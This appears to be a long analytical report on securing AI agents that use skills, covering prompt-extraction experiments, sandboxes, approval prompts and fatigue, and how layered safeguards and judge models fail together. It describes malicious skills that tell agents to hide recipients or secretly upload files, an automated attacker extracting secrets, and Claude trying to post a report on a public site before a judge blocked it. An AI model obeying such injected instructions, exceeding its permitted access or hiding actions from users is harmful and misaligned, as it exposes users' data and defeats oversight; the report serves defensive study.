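Researchers gave a chatbot a system prompt containing three secrets: a login token, a database ID and an escalation code. A second AI system then tried to extract them. It sent ten attacks per round, scored the replies, and used the most successful attacks to write the next ten. Both systems used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. Each secret in a reply added 0.30 to the score, the chatbot's name added 0.10, and each copied run of seven or more words added 0.05. The researchers treated a score of 0.9 as a critical leak.

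| Defence | Attacks before a critical leak |
|---|---|
| Screening of the user's messages by fixed patterns and a second model | About 390 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | About 490 |
| Tags marking the user's text as data | About 840 |
| A system prompt that ranks itself above the user | About 2,470 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | About 2,770 |
| All of the above together | None in 5,000 |
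| Output filter, alone or with all of the above | No leaks of any size |

Short tests would have been misleading because the attacks achieved almost nothing for a long period. With security rules at both ends of the prompt, the worst score was 0.05 after 25 rounds but had reached 0.95 by round 277.

Combining the weaker defences made a large difference. Without the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks produced a leak, and none scored above 0.10. Since one secret was worth 0.30, no reply contained a complete secret word for word. Deep and colleagues conclude that layers relying on the model can limit the severity of a leak but not prevent leaks. But the combination also screened the user's messages with separate software, so the model's compliance doesn't account for all of the improvement.

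The paper reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks with output filtering, but the runs it describes add up to 30,000 attacks. It says the researchers tested the filter three times alone and three times with the other defences, with 5,000 attacks per run.

A more serious limitation is that the filter and the scoring used nearly the same test. The filter blocked replies containing text from the system prompt, and the scoring looked for such text in the replies. The filter would therefore have stopped almost anything that could count as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both would miss a secret that the model had reworded, encoded or spelled out letter by letter. The scoring also gave the attacking system no incentive to produce such leaks. The result therefore shows only that persuasion couldn't get an exact copy of a secret past a fixed check.

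The researchers didn't report how many ordinary replies the filter blocked. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

The chatbot had no tools and answered one message at a time, so a secret could leave only in its reply. An agent can leak one in many more ways. In the customer-file example, the model writes a command, and another program reads the file and sends it, so a filter on the model's text would find no customer records. A filter on network traffic could look for them, but decrypting the traffic and recognising records that the program may have compressed is much harder than looking for three known strings.

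The evaluation supports keeping secrets out of a model's context. With no added defences and their usual safety settings on, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 each revealed the secrets within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reveal all three in one reply. Each model also acted as its own attacker, so Claude's slower result could reflect a weaker attacker as well as a stronger defence. A credential proxy would have avoided the problem because the model would never have had the secrets.

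### Are enforced limits enough?

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* claims that sandboxing leaves even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated" and unable to affect the user's overall security. But Anthropic's current documentation describes the sandbox as "not a complete isolation boundary".

Enforced limits are still a good place to start. A sandbox with no network access blocks the upload however the attacker words the instruction and however many times they try. A developer can also test the sandbox by trying a forbidden connection.

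**Harm inside the permitted scope.** An enforced limit can't stop a harmful action that looks the same as a permitted one. If an agent may email customers, an attacker can use it to email them false information. If a skill writes reports, a planted instruction can slant them, and the agent will still save them in the permitted location.

*Caging the Agents* compares its defences with 11 case studies from an earlier experiment in which researchers attacked agents in a live environment. According to its abstract, the defences cover all 11, but its table lists eight as addressed, one as partly addressed and one as out of scope. The remaining case wasn't an attack. For three of the nine cases covered at least partly, the only defence is the prompt layer, which Maiti considers the most brittle. In those three, someone impersonated the agent's owner, planted instructions in a document the agent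 relied on, or pressured the agent into harming itself. The containers and network lists don't check whether the right person is giving the orders. The comparison was also made only on paper, without repeating the attacks against the finished architecture.

Developers can respond by giving agents fewer permissions. The sales-report skill doesn't need the internet, so its agent could run without internet access. A company could also enforce some rules in software instead of in the prompt, for example by checking a sender's identity and refusing orders from strangers. But an agent that answers customers' emails needs both access to private records and a way to send messages. Telling a proper reply from a leak then takes judgement, whether by the acting model, a judge model or a person.

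Tight limits also block legitimate work. Many database tools can't connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox, even to permitted addresses, and Docker, a program for running containers, doesn't work there at all. Users can exempt such programs from the sandbox, but the programs then run with the user's full access.

Trębacz and colleagues report that users frustrated by the limits switch to full access or write overly broad rules. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that bypasses permissions. A looser sandbox that people keep on may therefore prevent more harm than a strict one that they turn off.

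Vendors have responded by letting agents work freely inside the sandbox and having a model review only the actions that would reach outside it. In OpenAI's illustration, the user would have faced 720 interruptions with manual approval but only three with Auto-review. In four of the seven denied cases, the agent found a safer way to continue by itself. The drawback is that a model's verdict, rather than a fixed limit, now determines what leaves the sandbox.

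**Misconfiguration.** Enforced limits protect only what they are configured to protect. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that models under test had reached real organisations from misconfigured environments. By default, Claude Code runs commands outside its sandbox if a missing component prevents the sandbox from starting. A downloaded project's settings can also loosen the sandbox, unless an administrator has made it mandatory.

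Misconfiguration is easier to fix than a model's unreliable compliance, because an administrator can find the fault and correct it for everyone. Anthropic lets companies require the sandbox, stop Claude Code from starting without it and prevent Claude Code from retrying commands outside it. Anthropic also suggests testing the sandbox by having Claude run commands that should fail. For the sales-report agent, that test should include trying to send a harmless file to an unlisted address through every tool the agent can use.

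Someone has to repeat these checks as settings change. The healthcare company gave the job to another AI agent, which could log in to all nine machines. It found the exposed keys, but anyone who hijacked the agent would gain the same access. Maiti therefore suggests considering ordinary scanning software instead, or separating the program that finds problems from the one that has permission to fix them.

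## Protections that need a person to see and decide

A sandbox can't tell whether an email to a customer is a proper reply or a leak. When software can't make that judgement, a developer can leave it to a person. Approval prompts and install warnings do this, and they don't depend on the acting model's compliance if the harness or the registry writes them. They depend instead on user visibility, which has four conditions:

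- The person sees the information that matters, such as where an upload is really going.
- The person sees it before the harm happens.
- The person understands what it means.
- The person can stop the action.

If any of these conditions fails, so does the protection.

### Warnings, prompts, logs and reports

| Protection | Does it show what matters? | In time? | Is it understandable? | Can the person stop the action? |
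|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install warning | It gives a scanner's verdict on one version of the skill | Yes, if the scan comes first | Only if it gives a reason | Yes, by not installing |
| Approval prompt | Yes, if the harness shows the exact request | Yes | Often not, if the request runs a script | Yes, by refusing |
| Activity log | It shows the agent's requests, but not everything a script did | Usually not | To a specialist | No, but they can limit later damage |
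| Agent's own report | Only what the model includes | Usually not | Yes, even when it is wrong | Rarely |

According to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Integrates VirusTotal Scanning to Detect Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), the ClawHub registry approves skills that VirusTotal rates benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans all active skills daily. But someone who has already installed a skill won't see a later warning unless they check the registry again or it notifies them. Takedowns have the same weakness, since people who installed a malicious skill can delete their copies only if they hear about it.

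Warnings also need to be right often enough for people to take them seriously. At the false-alarm rate *MalSkillBench* measured for the most sensitive scanner it tested, only about one warning in 150 would concern a malicious skill.

An approval prompt lets the user stop an action before it happens, but the user may not understand the prompt. An activity log may give a security specialist a clear record of an upload, but only after the data has gone. The specialist can still revoke stolen keys and remove the skill.

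### Visibility and compliance are separate

Phan's dependency map has separate columns for model compliance and for a user interface, because a protection can need either, both or neither.

| | Works with nobody watching | Needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| **Doesn't depend on the acting model's compliance** | A sandbox with no network access | An approval prompt that the harness builds from the exact command |
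| **Depends on the acting model's compliance** | A system prompt rule against sending confidential files outside the company | Principle 7, which tells the model to warn the user about biased content |

A protection that no longer depends on the model's compliance may still depend on a person. Suppose a developer moves a file check from SKILL.md into the harness, which displays a warning if the check fails. A hijacked model can no longer skip the check, but the warning is useless if the job runs overnight with nobody watching. A written rule can work with nobody watching, but only if the model follows it.

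Principle 7 works only if the model notices and reports a biased edit and the user then acts on the report. If a model reported 70% of biased edits and users acted on half of those reports, the instruction would stop only 35% of the edits.

A protection can also need a person for only some actions. For example, a judge model that refers unclear cases to the user decides clear cases itself but needs someone to decide the others.

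### How skills keep users uninformed

Some malicious skills tell the agent to hide what it is doing from the user. Liu and colleagues describe an email skill that told the agent to add the attacker as a hidden recipient without asking permission or mentioning it. They counted 20 such secrecy instructions in the malicious skills they confirmed. Another skill, Slack Bridge, forbade the agent to use the tool for asking the user questions.

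These instructions work against protections that depend on the model's compliance, such as a rule to ask before sending anything. They don't suppress a permission prompt from the harness, which appears whether or not the model asks. If that prompt showed every recipient, the user could spot the attacker's address. But three skills in the study used the Claude Code option that turns off permission checks, so a prompt from the harness is reliable only if skills can't change the settings that control it.

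Other skills are written to deceive the person who reads them before installation. Some contain instructions in invisible characters or in comments that don't appear when the page is displayed with formatting. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) also reports hidden instructions. Other skills contain false promises. All 85 skills from the most prolific publisher in Liu and colleagues' study included a promise never to transmit credentials, but installed code from a remote server.

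A reviewer can also miss a change because it is small. One skill was a copy of a legitimate 484-line PowerPoint skill, with three added lines instructing the agent to run a backup script that secretly uploaded the user's files. To catch the attack, a reviewer would have had to notice those lines and then open the script.

The added lines closely match a demonstration in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko, 2025), published a few months earlier, and the script has the same name. The skill may therefore be a copy of that research material rather than an independent attack.

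In that demonstration, Claude Code edited a presentation and ran the script, which sent the file to an outside server. In its closing summary, Claude Code told the user that it had made a backup. This could have been an honest mistake, because the model sees only a script's output and can take the script's name at face value. Asking the agent to report honestly therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

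The harness could give the user a more reliable report from its own records, listing the files that changed and the addresses that programs contacted. In this case, an unfamiliar address beside the word "backup" might have made the user suspicious, though only after the upload.

Misleading output can also get a person to complete the attack. When Schmotz and colleagues tried the same skill in Claude's web interface, network limits blocked the upload. They then changed the skill so that Claude's answer included a link containing a password from the presentation. Opening the link would have sent the password to the address in it, because the network limits covered only Claude's environment and not the user's browser.

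### Approvals that cover more than the person saw

Even a person who fully understands a request can approve too much. Schmotz and colleagues found that choosing "don't ask again" for a harmless action can also allow closely related harmful actions.

Broad approvals are common. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that bypasses permissions. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule allowing some shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic's announcement gives figures of 5% for rules that allow every shell command and another 43% for rules that allow any program in a language such as Python, which are almost as broad. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules.

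Installation approvals are broader still. Li and colleagues use the term "consent gap" for the difference between what users think they are approving and what the skill can then do. In December 2025, security researchers used a skill to exploit this gap and run working ransomware, which locks a victim's files. Once the user had approved the skill, it could download code, change files and open network connections without asking again.

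Reading the skill more carefully may not close this gap, because the user has no list of expected files and websites to compare with the permissions they are granting. Careful reading also can't reveal instructions that an attacker adds later, as on skills.sh.

Developers can make approvals narrower. A harness could tie each approval to the exact contents of a skill and prompt the user again if the contents change. It could also limit an approval to one command, destination or session. But narrower approvals produce more prompts, and people become less attentive as the number grows.

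### Approval by habit

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. It calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, meaning that the more requests people see, the less carefully they examine each one.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless. If 97 in every 100 requests were safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. The share of dangerous requests that people refuse is a more useful measure.

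Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous permission requests, using 1,053 paid professional testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This decline is consistent with people approving prompts out of habit. But even early in a session, about five testers in six approved the dangerous command, so fatigue during the session explains only part of the problem. Some testers may have formed the habit in earlier work, and others may not have understood the command.

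People might be more careful on their own computers than the testers were, since the testers worked in a special environment where they had no files of their own to lose. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published when announcing that a judge model would replace most prompts by default.

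Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded them for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a live database. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode were graded as containing such harm. Users weren't assigned to these modes at random and may have used them for different kinds of work, so the comparison can't show that the mode caused the difference.

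Sandboxing can reduce the number of permission prompts by letting commands run freely within fixed limits. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut prompts by 84%, so a developer who would have seen 50 would see eight. Judging by the tester study, that developer would be more likely to notice dangerous commands but would probably still miss most of them. Someone also has to set up the sandbox and adjust it whenever the agent needs a new capability.

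### Browser warnings and cookie banners

Phan suggests that agent software could label unverified skills but still let people use them, much as Google's Chrome browser did with sites that lack an encrypted HTTPS connection. Over about five years, Chrome moved from a neutral icon for those sites to a "Not Secure" label on all of them. It didn't block them, yet HTTPS became nearly universal.

The history supports part of this proposal. According to Phan, websites adopted HTTPS because the label made them look bad. The warning could therefore work even if most visitors ignored it. Free certificates also became widely available at the same time, so the label doesn't explain all of the adoption. A label for unverified skills might similarly lead honest authors to register and sign their work. It would do less to protect a user who had already decided to install an unverified skill, and an attacker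 could register too.

Phan also sees the weakness of relying on users and cites cookie banners as evidence. In one analysis, about 85% of users clicked "accept all" within seconds. Another, covering more than 1.2 million users, found that 68.9% closed or ignored the banner. We can't use these figures to predict how often people would ignore a warning about a malicious skill. Cookie banners appear everywhere and accepting cookies rarely causes immediate harm, so clicking quickly may be a reasonable way to save time.

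### The case for rare and specific requests

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans come up less often and describe the work in terms users care about, which may explain why people examine them more closely.

However, users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they spotted a danger. The acting model also writes the plan, so a hijacked model could leave out a theft. Plans seem to get more attention than permission prompts but give less reliable information. A harness could combine their strengths by pausing once before a serious action and showing the user facts from its own records in plain language.

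The request should also draw on something the user knows and the software doesn't. In the tester study, people caught only six dangerous commands that Anthropic's judge missed, while the judge caught 800 that people approved, so a person who reviews the same command with no extra knowledge adds very little. But an employee may know that the company doesn't own a "backup server", which neither the command nor the skill would reveal.

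Anthropic describes a case from its own staff's use of auto mode in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The judge blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next. The user had one clear decision to make, about a report they knew something about.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That is sensible if such changes are infrequent and the reviewer knows the system. But Anthropic's study doesn't compare different wordings of an approval request, so it can't show how many dangerous actions a rare, specific request would catch.

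### Where nobody is watching

Even a well-designed request needs somebody to answer it. Phan compares several ways of deploying an agent, which differ in who could respond:

| Deployment | Who could respond | Where a warning goes |
|---|---|---|
| Attended chat or terminal | The user, during the task | On the screen, unless the user has turned prompts off |
| Messaging agent | The person who sent the request, perhaps much later | Into the message thread, among the agent's other replies |
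| Scheduled job | Nobody during the run | Into a log, if anywhere |
| API service | Nobody, if another program made the request | To a program that may ignore it |

A messaging agent, used through a service such as Slack or email, falls between attended and headless use. Someone may read the warning, but it looks like any other text the agent writes in the thread. The harness could instead hold the action, send its own clearly marked request for approval and wait for an answer. It would also have to check who was answering, or an attacker with access to the thread could approve the action.

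Scheduled jobs often run with broad permissions because companies think of them as internal systems. In an API service, the last person to make a decision may have been the developer who set up the integration months earlier. The people who use the product may not know that it uses skills.

A user can also walk away from an attended session. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly because it lets Claude work for hours without interruption, so an administrator can't assume that somebody is watching just because a person started the session.

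### Refusing unverified skills by default

Phan argues that a headless deployment should decide which skills to trust before it runs them. The argument has four steps:

1. A warning protects only if somebody can act on it before the harm.
2. In a headless deployment, nobody can.
3. The software must therefore either run the skill or refuse it, and displaying a warning before running it makes no difference.
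4. Somebody must make that choice in advance, and software should refuse any skill that nobody has verified.

Before each job, the harness could check the installed files against a company's list of approved hashes and refuse any that didn't match. It would also notify the person responsible for the job, who could investigate later.

Phan proposes refusing a skill that has no record of its origin, but would let the deployment choose whether to refuse a skill that fails a signature or registry check, log the failure or alert someone later. Logging and late alerts don't stop the skill from running. A failed check is also stronger evidence of tampering than a missing record, so it makes sense to refuse in both cases.

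Refusing skills that are unsigned or have changed since approval can block legitimate work. If an author corrects a typo in a skill, its hash changes, and a morning report that depends on it won't arrive until someone approves the new version. An urgent security fix has to wait for approval too. Small companies that write their own skills may have no signing system, so the harness would refuse their skills until they set one up.

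A company could reduce this burden by running unverified skills in a sandbox without network access, passwords or private files. This would suit a skill that only formats text, but one that has to read customer records and send email couldn't do its job there. The company would also have to test or read each skill to work out what access it needs.

Refusal by default also doesn't cover every risk in a headless run, because a verified publisher may be malicious and an approved skill may open a hostile document. The job still needs limits on what it can do after the skill loads. If a judge would normally refer an action to a person, the harness should stop the action or end the job instead.

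The policy still requires a person to decide, but they do so when approving a skill rather than when it runs, so they have more time and can see the whole package. But if a company has 40 skills in its scheduled jobs and their authors update each one twice a month, somebody has to review 80 updates a month. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless updates may start approving them by habit too.

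## When layers fail together

A developer who stacks several protections usually expects the stack to be far stronger than its best layer. The standard argument for this has four steps:

1. Every layer misses some attacks.
2. The layers miss different attacks.
3. Harm happens only if every layer misses.
4. The share of attacks that get through is therefore the product of the layers' separate miss rates.

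Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give a formula for the probability that an attack gets past every layer. If the layers fail independently and miss the attack with probabilities m₁, m₂, …, mₙ, that probability is m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ. In their example, a model lets through 40% of direct prompt injections, a filter on its input misses 30% of those, and a filter on its output misses half of the ones that remain, so 6% succeed. They chose these numbers to illustrate the method and did not measure them.

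Every layer misses some attacks, and an attack has to get past only the layers that can act on it. In the same example, the input filter checks what the user types and not the documents the model retrieves, so adding it cuts the success rate of indirect injections only from 80% to 76%.

Most of the weight rests on the claim that layers miss different attacks. Multiplication needs a precise version of it, called statistical independence: knowing that one layer missed an attack must tell you nothing about whether the next layer will miss it. Without independence, the joint miss rate is the first layer's miss rate multiplied by the second layer's miss rate *on the attacks the first one missed*. For two layers that each miss 10% of attacks, the result could be anything from 0% to 10%:

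| Overlap between the two layers' misses | Second layer's miss rate on attacks the first missed | Attacks that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| What independence predicts | 10% | 1% |
| Half | 50% | 5% |
| Complete | 100% | 10% |

Each layer's miss rate is 10% in every row, so testing the layers separately can't show which row describes the stack. A stack's miss rate is sometimes lower than the product of its layers' miss rates, as it was for Badhe and Tiwari's two kinds of registry check. But the layers' misses can also overlap heavily, and then the product makes the stack look much safer than it is.

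### One event, several failures

In a common-cause failure, one event makes several layers fail at once. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a system built in triplicate.

For an agent that loads skills, the most important shared cause of failure is the model adopting an injected instruction. Suppose a company has three written protections against data theft: a rule in the system prompt, a security skill loaded at the start of each session, and an instruction to ask the user before any upload. Each misses 10% of attacks when tested alone. If they fail independently, 0.1% of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

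Now suppose that half of each layer's misses come from the model adopting the attacker's instruction. This happens in 5% of attacks, and all three layers then fail together. In the other 95% of attacks, the layers fail independently. Each layer still has to account for the other half of its misses, so its miss rate there is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.26%. The joint miss rate is:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526³ ≈ 0.0501

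About 5% of attacks succeed, 50 times the rate you get by multiplying the layers' individual failure rates. Out of 10,000 attacks, 500 succeed because of the shared event and only one or two because three layers failed separately.

The example also shows which improvements are worth making:

| Change to the stack | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| None | 5.01% |
| Add a fourth written rule with the same weakness | 5.00% |
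| Eliminate every miss that the shared event doesn't cause | 5.00% |
| Halve how often the model adopts the injected instruction | 2.51% |
| Add an independent enforced layer that misses 10% | 0.50% |

Eliminating the separate misses would barely reduce the number of successful attacks, but it would look like a great success in ordinary tests. Each layer's miss rate would fall from 10% to 5%, and multiplying the new rates would make the stack appear eight times safer.

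The enforced layer reduces the joint rate tenfold because the shared event doesn't disable it. It does this even though it misses as many attacks as each of the written rules.

Events other than hijacking can also disable several layers at once. When an agent runs overnight with nobody watching, approval prompts, on-screen warnings and referrals to a person all stop working. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of a request in Telugu, an Indian language, written in Latin letters. If the input filter can't read it, the output filter probably can't either, so miss rates measured in English are a poor guide to how the pair will perform in India. They also warn against using a judge from the same model family as the model it checks, because the same text may fool both.

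### Hard cases are enough

Layers can also fail together without a shared event, because some attacks are hard for all of them to catch. Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer.

Software redundancy was modelled on spare hardware. Physical parts wear out at different times, so a spare is likely to be working when the original breaks. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this doesn't automatically hold for software, which fails because of design mistakes. Redundancy helps only to the extent that separate teams make mistakes that show up on different inputs.

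Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked alone from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random test cases and compared their output with that of a program they trusted.

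Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and the other 21 were each correct on more than 99% of the tests. But several programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed together. Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes Knight and Leveson as rejecting the independence model at the 99% confidence level. Their conclusion applies to this one programming problem, and supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some of them of misstating what the study had done.

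As far as anyone knows, the students hadn't copied from each other. Knight and Leveson suspected that people working separately tend to make the same mistakes on the difficult parts of a problem. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

This effect can be strong. Suppose two layers face the same 1,000 attacks, of which 900 are easy to recognise and 100 are hard. Each layer misses 2% of the easy ones and 82% of the hard ones, which comes to 100 attacks, or 10%. Assume too that on any given attack, one layer's result doesn't affect the other's. Both layers miss about 67 of the hard attacks (100 × 0.82 × 0.82) and less than one of the easy ones. The joint miss rate is 6.8%, nearly seven times the 1% that comes from multiplying 10% by 10%.

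Yang credits this result to Eckhardt and Lee, who showed in 1985 that differences in difficulty between inputs are enough to make separately developed programs fail together. In 1989, Littlewood and Miller modelled programs developed by different methods, for which different inputs may be hard. Suppose the 100 attacks that are hard for one layer are easy for the other, and vice versa. Each layer still misses 10%, but together they now miss only about four attacks in 1,000, fewer than if they failed independently. A developer choosing a second layer should therefore look for one that does well on the attacks that are hard for the first, even if its overall miss rate is no better.

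This also explains why independence is hard to prove by testing. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for systems that must almost never fail, no experiment can justify assuming independence, and the other arguments for it are too weak for engineers to take it for granted. The problem is smaller for agents, which nobody yet expects to be that reliable, but it remains. To be 95% confident that a stack misses no more than 0.1% of attacks, a tester would need to run about 3,000 varied attacks without a single one getting past every layer. Most benchmarks for skills have far fewer.

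### Testing rules and judges together

Yang measured how often protections around an agent's actions fail on the same cases. Five layers assessed the same 1,119 labelled actions, so Yang could count joint misses directly. Of these actions, 560 should have been blocked, 379 should have been allowed and 180 needed only a warning. One layer was a set of fixed rules, and the other four were judge models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

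The results depended on whether the two layers worked in different ways:

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Predicted joint miss rate | Actual joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Multiplying the layers' separate miss rates gave a good estimate of how often the rules and a judge both missed a dangerous action, but it underestimated the joint misses of the two judges, Haiku and Opus, by a factor of nearly five. Opus also missed half of the dangerous actions that Haiku missed.

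To compare stacks whose layers have different miss rates, Yang calculates how many independent layers a stack is equivalent to:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the geometric mean of two rates is the square root of their product. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, the joint rate is 0.1², and the formula gives 2. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the joint rate is 0.1, and the formula gives 1.

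For the rules and Opus, the geometric mean is √(0.134 × 0.105), or about 0.119, and the joint rate is 7/560, or 0.0125. Dividing the logarithm of the joint rate by that of the geometric mean gives −4.38 / −2.13, or 2.06 layers. For Haiku and Opus, the geometric mean is 0.105 and the joint rate is 0.0518, which gives −2.96 / −2.25, or 1.32 layers. Using both judges therefore adds about a third of a layer over using one.

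Adding more judges brought only small gains. The three Claude judges together were worth 1.47 layers. Using judges from different companies didn't help much either. When Yang paired a DeepSeek judge with each of the others, the pairs were worth between 1.31 and 1.43 layers, about the same as two Claude judges.

A layer's accuracy on its own was also a poor guide to what it contributed. Adding a pack of rules about cloud computing cut the rule layer's miss rate in Yang from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting referrals to a person as misses). But when Yang added the improved rules to a stack of three judges, they caught nothing that the original rules hadn't. Nearly all of the dangerous actions that the new rules caught were already caught by all four judges. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of dangerous actions by itself, still caught a few that three judges had missed.

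### How far Yang's results go

**Independence is plausible but unproven.** Yang found no sign that the rules and judges failed together, but the data weren't precise enough to meet Yang's standard for independence. Under that standard, set before collecting the final data on three of the judges, a miss by the rules must not raise or lower the odds of a miss by the judge by more than a factor of two. For the rules and Opus, the odds could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.8 times as high after a miss by the rules. With only seven joint misses, a few more or fewer would change the result noticeably.

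**The rules had an advantage on most of the test cases.** Developers had tuned them on one collection of actions and added rules when cases in another exposed gaps. The rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in the remaining collection, which they didn't target. A layer that misses half of all attacks is not much use, even if it fails independently of the other layers. Combined with an independent judge that misses 10%, it would let 5.3% of attacks through, compared with 0.6% for rules that miss 6%. The equivalent-layer count would be 2 in both cases, because it measures independence and not quality.

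Yang also tested the layers on a set of risky commands from another research team. Every layer missed most of them. For pairs that combined rules with a judge, the misses fell only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The judges' misses still overlapped more with each other than with the rules' misses.

**The results depend on how you score a referral.** A judge that answers "send to human review" has neither allowed nor stopped the action. GPT-5.5 did this much more often than the other judges. Whether referrals count as catches or as misses makes a large difference to some stacks and almost none to others:

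| Stack | Equivalent layers (joint misses) if referrals count as catches | If referrals count as misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 2.06 (7) | 2.09 (7) |
| Haiku and Opus | 1.32 (29) | 1.32 (35) |
| All four judges | 1.79 (5) | 1.65 (19) |
| Rules and all four judges | 2.25 (2) | 2.77 (2) |

The number of dangerous actions that got past all four judges rose from 5 to 19 when there was nobody to answer referrals. The choice of scoring reversed five of Yang's conclusions in all. The figures in the last row come from only two joint misses, so they are very rough.

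**Models changed during the study.** When Yang requested Claude Opus 5, the older Opus 4.8 answered in 50 of 112 batches, and usually only the record of each call showed the change. Yang repeated the tests with fixed versions of the Claude models. Individual judges' miss rates changed a lot (the newer Sonnet had missed 95 dangerous actions and the older one missed 21), but the judges' misses still overlapped with each other and not, as far as Yang could detect, with those of the rules. This pattern is therefore more trustworthy than any of the percentages.

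There was no adaptive attacker to revise actions after seeing them blocked, so the joint miss rates apply only to this collection of actions and don't measure what a determined opponent could achieve.

Yang couldn't determine why the judges' misses overlapped. Shared difficulty accounted for between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on the method. Actions with disguised commands fooled several judges at once less often than other actions did, though there were very few such cases.

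### Three ways to measure joint failure

The obvious way to find out whether two layers fail together is to attack each one and compare what gets through. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, show that this experiment answers a different question from the one a developer needs answered. They separate three measures:

| Measure | What the attacker does | What it reveals |
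|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | Writes a new prompt for each layer | Whether the same harmful request can get past each layer in some form |
| Shared failure | Sends the same prompt to each layer | Whether the layers miss the same text |
| Assembled stack | Attacks all the layers at once | What gets through the system as deployed |

For example, an attacker might get the same request past two layers by wording it differently for each. If each layer would catch the wording that fooled the other, the layers share a vulnerability, but neither wording gets past both. The product argument is about layers failing on the same text, while a company deploying the stack needs to know how the whole stack performs.

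Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot from 2023. Two safeguards checked for unusual text, two examined the chatbot's internal activity, and one was a separate guard model that classifies requests and answers as safe or harmful. The sixth was a system prompt that encourages refusal. The seventh was a program that scrambles a few characters in several copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the answers. The researchers used an automated search to try to get the chatbot to comply with 100 harmful requests, and repeated it three times.

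With no safeguards, the search succeeded on 74% of requests. The guard model reduced this to 3%, and the scrambling program reduced it to 65%. The other five safeguards made no clear difference, with success rates between 72% and 75%.

The safeguards appeared to fail together mainly because the search kept succeeding on the same easy requests. Leaving out the guard model, which blocked nearly everything, the correlation between any two safeguards was between 0.49 and 0.65 (0 means no relationship and 1 means they fail on exactly the same requests). When the researchers ran the same search twice against the chatbot with no safeguards, the two runs had a similar correlation of 0.62. Differences in request difficulty explained 71% of the average correlation between safeguards.

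One text filter and one internal monitor had a correlation of 1 on the same 800 attack prompts because neither blocked anything. Four of the seven safeguards left the chatbot's answers almost unchanged. A high blocking rate could also be misleading. On a second chatbot, Llama 2, an internal monitor blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but hardly reduced successful attacks, because nearly all of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. To notice either problem, a tester also has to run the same prompts without safeguards.

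**The assembled stack.** With the guard model included, 2.3% of attacks got past all seven safeguards, which is too close to the guard's own 3% to show that the other six added anything. The result for those six without the guard is more informative:

| Estimate for the six safeguards | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Product of the separate success rates | 14% |
| Share of requests that got past every safeguard in separate attacks | 47% |
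| Attack on the assembled stack | 57% |
| Attack on the best single safeguard | 65% |

A developer would get 14% by multiplying the paper's results, though the paper doesn't report that figure. It is so far off because the chatbot resists 26% of the attacks without any safeguards. Each safeguard's result includes that resistance, so multiplying six results counts it six times.

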